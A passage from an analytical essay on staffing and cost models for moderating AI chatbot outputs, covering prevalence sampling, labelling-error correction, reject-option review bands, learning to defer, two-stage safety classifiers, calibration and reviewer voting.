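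The operator can do better by sampling outputs with high scores more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose reviewers label 5,000 random flagged outputs and 5,000 random cleared ones. They should find about 413 violations among the flagged outputs. Each labelled flagged output stands for about 22 flagged outputs (108,900 / 5,000), which gives an estimate of 9,000 violations in that group. Each labelled cleared output stands for about 1,978. With the same 10,000 labels, the typical error in the estimate of total violations falls from about 3,200 to about 1,500.

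Most of the remaining error comes from the cleared outputs. Only one in about 9,900 of them is a violation, so a sample of 5,000 would contain none three times out of five, and the operator would then estimate 9,000 violations in total. If the sample contained one, the estimate would be about 11,000. Searching for misses among cleared outputs is a separate problem, but even a rough base rate requires labelling some of them.

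*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. Every item can enter the sample, but an item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and the number of people who saw it. Pinterest then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. For three policies, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

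Relying too heavily on the score when choosing items to label can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, selecting items with probability proportional to their score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. When the probability was proportional to the fourth power of the score, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

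Pinterest counts views, so a violation that a thousand people see counts a thousand times. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so an AI company would probably do better to count outputs, conversations or accounts. The choice affects staffing, because if a few hundred accounts produce most of the 10,000 violations, reviewers who judge whole accounts have far fewer cases to decide.

### Correcting for labelling errors

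The people or models that label the sample also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, their false alarms distort the estimate most. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are violations, and reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% label a random sample. They correctly mark 0.08% of the outputs as violations and wrongly mark about another 1%. The measured base rate is therefore 1.08%, more than ten times the true rate. According to Dobi and colleagues, when the true rate is 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false even if the labeller wrongly marks only 0.1% of harmless items.

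If the operator knows the labellers' error rates, it can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reviewers above, this is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 ÷ 0.79 = 0.001, the correct 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the operator believed the specificity was 99.1%, the formula would give 0.23%, and at 98.9% it would give about −0.03%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is weak, because the denominator is close to zero.

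Measuring specificity that precisely takes a very large number of harmless outputs with reliable labels. It is often easier to have specialists read every output that the first labellers marked as a violation. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 108 of these, roughly 100 of them harmless. Specialists could remove most of the false alarms in a day or two, and the operator would then only need to correct for the violations that the first labellers missed.

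Pinterest has a language model label the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and has people check a random part of it. Its budget ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of the three policies, which is enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%. At 100,000 labels a day, the imaginary operator would need four days to collect its 384,000 labels. The labelling model should be separate from the classifier, as it is at Pinterest. If both miss the same kind of violation, the estimated base rate will be too low and the classifier's recall will look better than it is.

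### Precision in tests and in live use

Developers often test a classifier on a set with about as many violations as harmless items, because a realistic mixture would contain almost no violations. If half the items were violations, the classifier in the running example would have a precision of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%. In live use, its precision is 8.3% with the same recall and false alarm rate.

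OpenAI (2026) discussed this problem in the model card for a classifier it released in November 2026, which looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. The card describes how the classifier was built and how well it works, and has a section on precision in live use. ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety software, calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST says the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, which organisations need to know when they set thresholds and plan for human review.

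OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The images it flagged were about twice as likely to show abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. This is consistent with the estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% of the flags gives 1.92 times the precision. A 48% cut in flags would reduce the imaginary operator's review team from 1,134 people to about 590.

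These relative figures don't show how many flags are wrong. Doubling precision could mean going from 4% to 8% or from 40% to 80%, and the two cases need very different review teams. Early users of the classifier have more concrete results. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, and the companies presumably have different base rates, so another company couldn't assume either figure applies to its own traffic.

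Recall depends on which violations are in the test set, though not on the base rate. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. An operator that planned around a single average would underestimate how many images of Black children it was missing. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards at all.

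### Pricing a miss, a false alarm and a review

The cost of reviews is the easiest to estimate. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50, and 108,900 reviews a day cost $272,250, or about $99 million a year. With the better classifier, reviews would cost about $17 million a year.

The cost of a miss depends on how severe the violation is, how likely someone is to act on the output, and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere. A missed spam message might cost a few cents. For the worst violations, the operator has to guess. If one missed answer about weapons in a million contributed to an attack that did $10 billion of damage, the average miss would cost $10,000, but nobody can confidently rule out a chance ten times higher or lower. It therefore makes sense to estimate the cost of each kind of violation separately. An average of $50 could describe 2,800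 moderately harmful outputs, or 2,799 trivial ones and one that did $140,000 of damage.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does after a flag. Sending the question to a weaker model does the user very little harm if that model can answer it. OpenAI now warns people who try to find abuse material in ChatGPT, removes the conversation, and pauses the account for 24 hours. When its child safety team identifies abuse material, OpenAI immediately bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). An innocent user could then lose their work and face a police inquiry.

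A company may accept many false alarms when it thinks a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a biology classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

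In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote its rules for which topics to block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new training data. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now trigger far fewer fallbacks, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research.

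If nearly all the questions that Anthropic unblocked were harmless, at most about 15% of the earlier fallbacks involved anything it still wants to block. That is a rough upper limit on the old classifier's precision, and the true figure for dangerous requests must be far lower, since most people who ask about virology aren't planning an attack. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no figure for misses. The 85% measures how many false alarms Anthropic could avoid, but Anthropic doesn't say how many users the change affected or how much the false alarms had harmed them.

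### Do false alarms dominate the bill?

The fifth prediction from the crowd studies was that false alarms limit how much a company can save. The imaginary operator's price ratio can't fall below about 0.01, because people still have to read 99,900 harmless outputs out of 10 million. That is a 99% saving compared with having people read everything, which no company would ever do. The operator still pays $249,750 a day for reviews of harmless outputs, 92% of its review bill.

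The total cost also includes lost service, wrongful bans and misses. The table below uses assumed costs of $0.50 for a blocked harmless answer, $200 for a wrongful ban and $50 for a miss. Reviewers have a specificity of 95%, so they wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms, and one in ten of those mistakes leads to a ban.

| Daily cost | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing harmless outputs | $249,750 | $24,975 |
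| Reviewing violations | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Blocking harmless answers | $49,950 | $4,995 |
| Wrongful bans | $99,900 | $9,990 |
| Misses | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | $562,100 | $202,460 |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, false alarms account for 71% of the total, so the prediction holds. With a rate of 0.1%, they account for only 20%, and misses for 69%. The result also depends on how much a miss costs. Misses cost more in total than false alarms once the average miss costs about $143 at the 1% rate, or about $14 at the 0.1% rate. False alarms are therefore likely to cost more for spam and other minor violations, while misses would cost more for weapons at either rate.

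The operator can use the same prices to decide when a stricter threshold is worthwhile. Suppose that lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the classifier's recall from 90% to 70%. Each day, the process would then miss 1,600 more violations but save about $230,000 in reviews, or $144 per extra miss. Including the avoided blocks and bans raises the saving to about $228 per extra miss. That trade is worthwhile for spam but not for anything much worse.

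It could also reduce the time spent on each false alarm. If reviewers could dismiss harmless outputs in 30 seconds and still spend five minutes on each violation, the original 108,900 flags would need only 198 reviewers, the same number as with the better classifier. But reviewers who expect 11 of every 12 flags to be false alarms might dismiss some violations just as quickly.

### Signs that the estimates were wrong

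The number of flags is the first figure the operator will see, but it is a poor measure of the base rate. If violations doubled to 20,000 a day, the classifier would flag only about 9,000 more outputs, an increase of 8%. A rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.09% would increase flags by the same amount. The operator can tell the two cases apart by having specialists label a random sample of the review queue to estimate its precision, which would rise to about 15% in the first case and fall slightly in the second.

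The share of flags that reviewers uphold is another check. In the running example, reviewers should uphold 7,200 violations and 4,995 false alarms, or about 11% of the queue. If they uphold 25%, violations may be more common than expected, or the reviewers may be much harsher than the operator thought. Successful appeals would suggest that the reviewers are too harsh, although many wrongly banned users probably never appeal.

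A very low flag rate is reassuring only if the operator knows the classifier's recall is high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines automated judges that look for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one case the judge reported no defects, but it could recognise only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. With recall that low, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, though the paper gives this range only as a rough illustration.

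User reports and hotline reports can't establish how rare violations are. Dobi and colleagues found that Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. ROOST notes that reports to child safety hotlines may rise as more organisations get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse material stays the same.

A sudden rise in the estimated base rate may come from labellers' false alarms, which push the estimate up when violations are rare. Before Pinterest accepts such a rise as real, it labels the same items again and sends the ones that affect the estimate most to policy experts. In many of its policy areas, daily swings come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post, and a larger sample would not fix either.

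In Pinterest's simulations, a less accurate risk score left the estimate unbiased but widened its margin of error by 27% to 63%, because the sample contained fewer violations. If an AI company samples outputs by its own classifier's scores, a widening margin could therefore be an early sign that users' behaviour has changed in ways the classifier misses, and that the 90% recall in the company's staffing plan is out of date.

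## Choosing which outputs a person should see

Once a classifier has scored an output, the operator can clear it, block it or pay a person to read it. The rule for choosing among these goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which a recognition system could withhold an answer, incurring a penalty, when its confidence was too low. Researchers call this the reject option.

In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining to answer. If an item is positive with probability *p*, the average penalty is *p* for answering "negative" and 1 − *p* for answering "positive". The system should decline when both are greater than *c*. With a *c* of 0.2, it answers when *p* is below 20% or above 80%, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know the probability exactly.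 For example, it gives the same answer whether an item is 88% or 96% likely to be positive, because both are above 80%.

### The review band

With AI outputs, a miss and a false alarm have different costs, and the person who takes over can also be wrong. If *p* is the probability that an output with a given score is a violation, the three options cost:

Clearing = *p* × miss cost

Blocking = (1 − *p*) × false alarm cost

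Review = staff time + *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × miss cost + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × false alarm cost

The operator picks the cheapest. The range of scores in which review is cheapest is the *review band*.

Suppose that for some serious kind of fraud a miss costs $500, blocking a harmless answer costs $20 and a review costs $5. If reviewers make no mistakes, sending an output to one costs only the $5. Clearing an output that has probability *p* of being harmful has an expected cost of $500 × *p*, which is more than $5 when *p* is above 1%. Blocking it has an expected cost of $20 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $5 when *p* is above 75%. The review band therefore runs from 1% to 75%.

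Without reviewers, the operator would switch from clearing to blocking at a score of about 3.8% (20 / 520), where either choice costs about $19. A perfect reviewer saves about $14 on an output with that score, more than at any other score. So the most valuable outputs to review here are probably harmless.

Now suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A review costs $5 in staff time, plus *p* × 0.2 × 500 for missed violations and (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 20 for false alarms, which comes to 6 + 99*p*. The lower end of the band rises from 1% to about 1.5%, while the upper end falls from 75% to about 12%. The operator should block everything above the upper end without review.

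Blocking an output can cost less than sending it to a reviewer even when the classifier's estimate is near 50%, where a person seems most useful. Blocking an output that is 50% likely to be a violation costs $10 on average. If a reviewer sees it instead, there is a 10% chance that it's a violation and the reviewer lets it through, and that risk alone adds an average cost of $50.

A review is useful only if the reviewer's answer could change the decision. If the reviewer calls that output harmless, the probability that it's a violation drops from 50% to about 17%, which is still far above 3.8%, so the operator should block it anyway. With this reviewer, a "harmless" verdict can justify clearing an output only if the classifier initially put the probability below about 16%, and the $5 fee lowers that limit to 12%.

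The reviewer's sensitivity affects the upper end of the band much more than specificity does. With specificity at 95%, the upper end is 74% for a reviewer who recognises every violation, 32% for one who recognises 95% of them and 20% for one who recognises 90%. With sensitivity at 80%, raising specificity from 95% to 99% moves the upper end only from 11.8% to 12.4%.

The band is also narrower for more serious violations. If missing a violation costs $5,000 and the reviewer is the same, the band runs from about 0.15% to 1.4%. The rule would therefore block almost anything that looks like one of the worst violations, much as Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

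### When a weak suspicion isn't enough

Of every 100 outputs blocked at a score of 12%, 88 are harmless. The rule still favors blocking them because it is based on average costs, and $20 is small next to $500. But an average doesn't show how the false alarms are distributed among users. If they fall mostly on the same few thousand toxicologists, those users effectively lose the service.

The calculation also changes if the operator bans the user instead of withholding one answer. If a false alarm then costs $200 and everything else stays the same, the band for the 80% reviewer runs from about 4% to 64%. At $2,000, which might be closer to the cost of a wrongful report to the police, the band runs from 21% to 95%. An operator could reasonably withhold an answer at 12% without human review and still require a person to approve any action against the account.

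At the prices in the previous section, a review costs $2.50 and blocking a harmless answer costs only $0.50. No single answer falls in the review band, because blocking it always costs less than reviewing it. Reviewers would be worth paying only for decisions where a mistake costs more, such as a wrongful ban at $200. This fits the process OpenAI describes, which blocks answers automatically and involves people later, when an account is at stake.

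Operators can also take a milder step while they wait for a reviewer. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes social networks showing flagged posts to fewer people until a reviewer has checked them. The networks can then flag more posts, because a reviewer makes the final decision. An AI company can't show a private answer to fewer people, but it can send the question to a weaker model, which similarly reduces the harm from a false alarm.

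### Which outputs to read first

The band may contain more outputs than the staff can read, so the operator also needs to decide which to review first. The table below compares four hypothetical outputs. As before, blocking a harmless output costs $20 and a review costs $5. The gain from review is the cost of the cheapest automatic action minus the cost of review.

| Output | Probability of violation | Cost of a miss | Severity × probability | Cheapest automatic action | Gain, perfect reviewer | Gain, 80%/95% reviewer |
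|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $500 | $450 | Block, $2 | −$3 | −$93 |
| B | 50% | $100 | $50 | Block, $10 | $5 | −$5.50 |
| C | 3% | $500 | $15 | Clear, $15 | $10 | $6 |
| D | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | Block, $19.60 | $14.60 | −$6.40 |

An operator that reads the highest scores first would read the outputs in the order A, B, C, D. Reading the most uncertain first, those closest to 50%, gives B, A, C, D. Ranking by severity times probability gives A, D, B, C. Ranking by expected gain with a perfect reviewer gives D, C, B and leaves A unread, because the classifier can block A by itself. With the weaker reviewer, only C is worth reading.

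The best order depends on what happens to the outputs nobody reads. If the operator won't block anything without a person's approval, unread violations go through. The gain from a perfect review is then severity times probability, minus the fee, so A should come first. If all violations are equally severe, this is the same as reading the highest scores first. Reading the most uncertain outputs first is right when the classifier decides the unread cases and both errors cost the same. If a missed violation costs $500 and a wrongful block costs $20, an operator that wants to read the hardest cases should read outputs with a violation probability near 3.8% instead of 50%.

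Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the first two orders for moderating toxic comments. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on similar discussions and on comments from news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator who never erred read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the classifier decided the rest.

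Review efficiency is the share of comments sent to the moderator that the classifier would have gotten wrong. The combined accuracy is the classifier's own accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the review efficiency. If a classifier is 96% accurate and a moderator reviews 5% of comments with an efficiency of 40%, accuracy rises to 98%.

Reading the comments the classifier was least certain about first gave better overall results than reading the most toxic-looking ones first. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the order helped more than any change to the classifier. But when the moderator could read a larger share of the comments, reading by toxicity became more efficient. This happened at a smaller share on the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer. Kivlichan and colleagues think reading by toxicity improves because the classifiers made more false alarms than misses,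 so a moderator working down the toxic-looking comments eventually corrects many errors. They also suggest mixing the two orders if only a moderator may remove a comment.

On social media, a post's severity depends partly on how many people will see it. *QUEST* (2021), which simulates review queues, ranks posts with formulas that combine predicted probabilities of different kinds of content and account for how fast posts spread. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) measures the harm of delay by the views a post collects while it waits, and finds that waiting briefly to see whether a video becomes popular can help. Views matter much less for private chatbot answers.

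Reviewers who read outputs strictly in order of risk score can also waste time on near-duplicates. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, grouped related messages within online discussions and took the riskiest message from each group in turn. When 60 messages were selected from the same 20 discussions, this method found 58 harmful messages on average, compared with 55 when messages were selected in order of risk. When 3 to 10 messages were selected from every discussion, grouping raised recall by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The gain is modest and comes mostly from one Chinese platform, but it doesn't require a better classifier. An AI company might gain more by grouping outputs by account, because a persistent user can produce dozens of nearly identical flags.

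### Risk against review value

Reviewing an output that is very likely to be wrong can still be a poor use of a reviewer's time. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying its probability of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could fix it, and its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. Their test set has 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims.

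In the main test, reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers had to go unread. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of them unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. But ranking by risk picked about 43 wrong answers that the available evidence could correct, while ranking by review value picked about 102. After correction, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained when ranking by risk and 71.6% when ranking by review value.

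This improvement meant that more of the serious errors went unread. Weighted by impact, the share of wrong answers left unread rose from 55% to 67%. The review-value queue caught nearly all the wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, but none of the claims that overstated the scope of the evidence. A company that ranked AI outputs this way could have its reviewers spend the day on obvious spam while subtle questions about weapons remained in the queue.

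The result also depends on Park and colleagues' hand-set estimates of how fixable each kind of error is. When they changed these estimates at random by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, review value still beat risk in 84% of trials. When they raised all of them by 0.2, review value did slightly worse than risk. No people took part in the main test; fixed rules determined which errors counted as corrected.

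In content review, the nearest equivalent of a "fixable" item is probably an output for which a person's verdict can still change something. A reviewer can't take back an answer that the user read last week, but can stop the account from getting more. Reviewing a moderately suspicious message from an active account could therefore be more useful than reviewing a blatant one from an account the company has already banned.

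### Predicting who will judge better

The band calculation assumes that reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity on every output. But they may be good at recognising scams and poor at recognising coded chemistry questions. In a method called learning to defer, a model is trained to predict, for each output, whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method for training a model to defer to a human expert. Each training example contains an item, its correct label and the expert's answer. The model scores each possible label and the option to defer. Training raises the score of the correct label on every item, and raises the "defer" score on items the expert got right. On a new item, the model chooses the option with the highest score. A well-trained model defers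 whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

An operator can choose which outputs a person should see without retraining its classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds deferral to a fixed classifier. The method passes an item to the expert when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

The standard method counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so when violations are rare, the model learns to clear outputs that people should see. If an output is 4% likely to be a violation, a classifier that calls it harmless is right 96% of the time. The reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right only 94.4% of the time, so the model wouldn't defer to the reviewer. At the prices above, however, a review is cheaper, at about $10 compared with about $19 for the cheapest automatic action. An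 operator therefore has to put its own costs into the training.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating posts and videos that takes costs into account. A language model gives a verdict, and a second, simpler model estimates whether it is right, using the probabilities of the language model's possible answers and its stated confidence. The language model can also answer that the evidence is insufficient or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Cases with insufficient evidence go to senior reviewers, and policy gaps go to the people who write the rules. This seems sensible, since an ordinary reviewer can't fix a gap in the policy.

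Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, which they estimated from lost customers. With a perfect reviewer and accurate probabilities, it would then pay to escalate only verdicts that are more than 64% likely to be wrong. If a missed violation cost $500 and a review cost $5, the threshold for escalating a "harmless" verdict would be 1%. An AI company may be able to use this method for its worst violations, but it would need a much lower threshold than 64%.

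Learning to defer also needs data on how reviewers perform, and the operator has this only for outputs it sent to them. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model both this problem and the delay in reviewers' answers when the queue is long. Reviewers' accuracy can also change during the day, for example because they get tired. Mou and colleagues gave their model the expert's recent record, which improved results in three tasks, including hate speech detection, though the experts were simulated.

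### What a fallible reviewer does to the savings

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested deferral with separate costs for misses, false alarms and reviews, and with reviewers who make mistakes. Their setting was far from content moderation. A classifier predicted whether the Columbia River would be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon, and an expert could check the prediction. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1.

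With a perfect reviewer, the main options cost as follows on 1,208 test days:

| Policy | Days reviewed | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, warning above 50% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Classifier alone, threshold adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Learned estimate of the classifier's errors | 44% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence | 31% | 0.416 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

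These figures support the crowd studies' first prediction, that a mix of classifiers and people costs less than people alone. Chow's rule cost less than half as much as reviewing every day, including the cost of the remaining errors. But most of the improvement over the ordinary classifier came from adjusting its threshold, which needs no reviewers, so an operator should probably try that before hiring any.

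The learned estimate, which combined six kinds of signal, ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it led to higher costs. Under the cost rule, a prediction of a safe day needed review once its chance of error reached 1%, and Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 examples to learn such small probabilities from. The learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six of 13 classifiers. At fixed review rates, no ranking method was consistently best.

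Yu and colleagues then simulated a reviewer who makes mistakes. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases they review, which here meant being right more than 93% of the time. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the average cost rose to 1.994. When the policy took the reviewer's errors into account, it sent fewer days for review and the cost fell to 1.563, still much more than the 0.596 of the adjusted classifier alone. The policy could only accept the classifier's original verdict or call the reviewer. It couldn't issue a warning on a weak suspicion, which added a lot to the cost. Such a warning is the equivalent of the automatic blocking that replaced most of the review band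 in the fraud example.

The prediction failed when Yu and colleagues moved the classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. At eight of them, reviewing every day gave the lowest loss, assuming a perfect reviewer. A rule that picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each item can always choose review, so it should do at least as well as reviewing everything, but only if the classifier's probabilities are right. Chow's rule sent at most 36% of days for review at any of the new stations, because the classifier assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers.

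### A first stage that escalates

A classifier that uses little compute can pass outputs to a better classifier instead of a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design at Anthropic for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version ran one fairly large classifier on every conversation. In the two-stage version, a model about a third of the size screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse.

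The small model can flag far more than it could if it refused requests itself, because a wrong refusal annoys a user, whereas a wrong escalation costs perhaps a fraction of a cent in computing. Under the routing rule, this means the threshold for escalating can be very low. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the small model caught the vast majority of their known attack examples. The whole system refused only 0.036% of real traffic, or about one request for every 280 that the small model escalated.

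The two-stage system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single classifier and was about as hard to get around. Updating the large classifier cut the cost by a factor of three, and adding the small model in front cut it by a further factor of about 1.8. The small model accounts for about 77% of the remaining cost because it has to read everything.

A later version replaces the small model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated 5.5% of outputs for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. At these rates, the operator with 10 million outputs a day would have 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals a day. If people spent five minutes reviewing each refusal, the operator would need about 52 reviewers.

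The second prediction was that a weak classifier helps more as a prior than as the final decision, and this design supports it. For escalated conversations, the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the larger classifier's at 45%, so the probe's score affects the result but doesn't determine it alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's than the small model's were, so combining them helped more. For the other 94.5% of traffic, however, the probe's score alone determines the outcome.

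*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models as content moderators on about 1,400 items. Gemma-2-9B flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. Gemma flags too many harmless items to block outputs without human review, but it would be a usable first stage, although reviewers would have to check many harmless outputs. OLMo would be a poor first stage because reviewers would never see the harmful outputs it missed.

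Hu also measured how much it helped to send a person the half of the items each model was least confident about. On the other half, Gemma's error rate was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items, but OLMo's was still 24.7%. A weak classifier can be used to choose what reviewers see only if it is less confident when it is wrong, which was an assumption behind the second prediction.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

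The routing rule needs *p* to be a real probability. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the actual rates of violations, so that about 10 of every 100 outputs scored at 10% are violations. A classifier can rank outputs well without being calibrated. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which Chow's rule performed badly because the probabilities were wrong.

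All six general-purpose language models that Hu tested were overconfident. For the five in the main ranking, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 13 to 37 percentage points. A correction called temperature scaling reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts each probability to log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), divides by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and converts back. A score of 99% becomes 85% with the smallest constant Hu found, 2.7, and 62% with the largest, 9.0.

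This correction improves the boundaries of the review band, but it doesn't change the order of the outputs, so it can't help an operator that always reads a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Confident mistakes can still fall outside the band, where no reviewer will see them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often safety classifiers are wrong with a confidence above 90%, and finds that some of the most accurate ones do badly on this measure.

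Scores also become misleading when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the items are violations, and the operator then uses it on traffic where 0.1% are. The odds for every score fall by a factor of about 1,000. A score of 90%, which meant odds of 9 to 1 on the test set, now means odds of about 0.009 to 1, or a probability of 0.9%. That is too low even for the perfect reviewer's band, which runs from 1% to 75%. The band would correspond to test-set scores from about 91% to 99.97%, so decisions about what to send to review would depend on small differences near the top of the scale.

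*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found the same kind of problem in medical images. Calibration got worse as the base rate moved away from its value in the development data, and thresholds tuned on that data didn't carry over. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a simple repair, which adds one constant to the log-odds of every score. The constant is chosen so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in a labelled sample from the new setting. This works well if only the base rate has changed, but it can't correct for a new kind of violation that the classifier doesn't recognise.

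An operator can check calibration by grouping recent outputs by score, having specialists label a random sample from each group, and comparing each group's average score with its share of violations. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 labelled outputs in each group.

| Score range | Average score | Violations found | Action by score | Action by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | Review | Clear |
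| 5% to 12% | 8% | 3% | Review | Review |
| 12% to 75% | 45% | 9% | Block | Review |
| Above 75% | 93% | 41% | Block | Block |

The actions are for a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. This classifier is overconfident, so the operator reviews outputs it should clear and blocks outputs it should review. Each mistake costs $3 to $4 at the prices above, but with 100,000 flags a day that could add up to a few hundred thousand dollars.

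The check works less well at the bottom of the scale, where violations are so rare that a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.

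## Choosing how many reviewers judge each output

When each reviewer misses one violation in five, the review band is narrow. The operator can widen it by having several people judge the same output and following the majority.

Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they err independently, so one reviewer's mistake on an output doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of seven 96.7%. The first two extra reviewers add 9.6 percentage points, the next two 4.6, and the two after that 2.5.

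The same calculation works separately for sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, a majority of three reviewers would recognise 89.6% of violations instead of 80%, and pass 99.3% of harmless outputs instead of 95%.

Voting helps only when each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of judging a hard output correctly, a majority of three has a 35% chance and a majority of five has a 32% chance.

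### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Now suppose every reviewer misjudges the same 10% of outputs. Each reviewer judges eight-ninths of the others correctly, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three reviewers gets 96.6% of the other outputs right, which is about 87% of all outputs. A majority vote of five reaches 89%, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

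Shared mistakes also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, showed how to work out three workers' error rates from how often each pair agrees. Two workers agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If *q*₁₂ is the share of items on which workers 1 and 2 agree, worker 1's error rate is:

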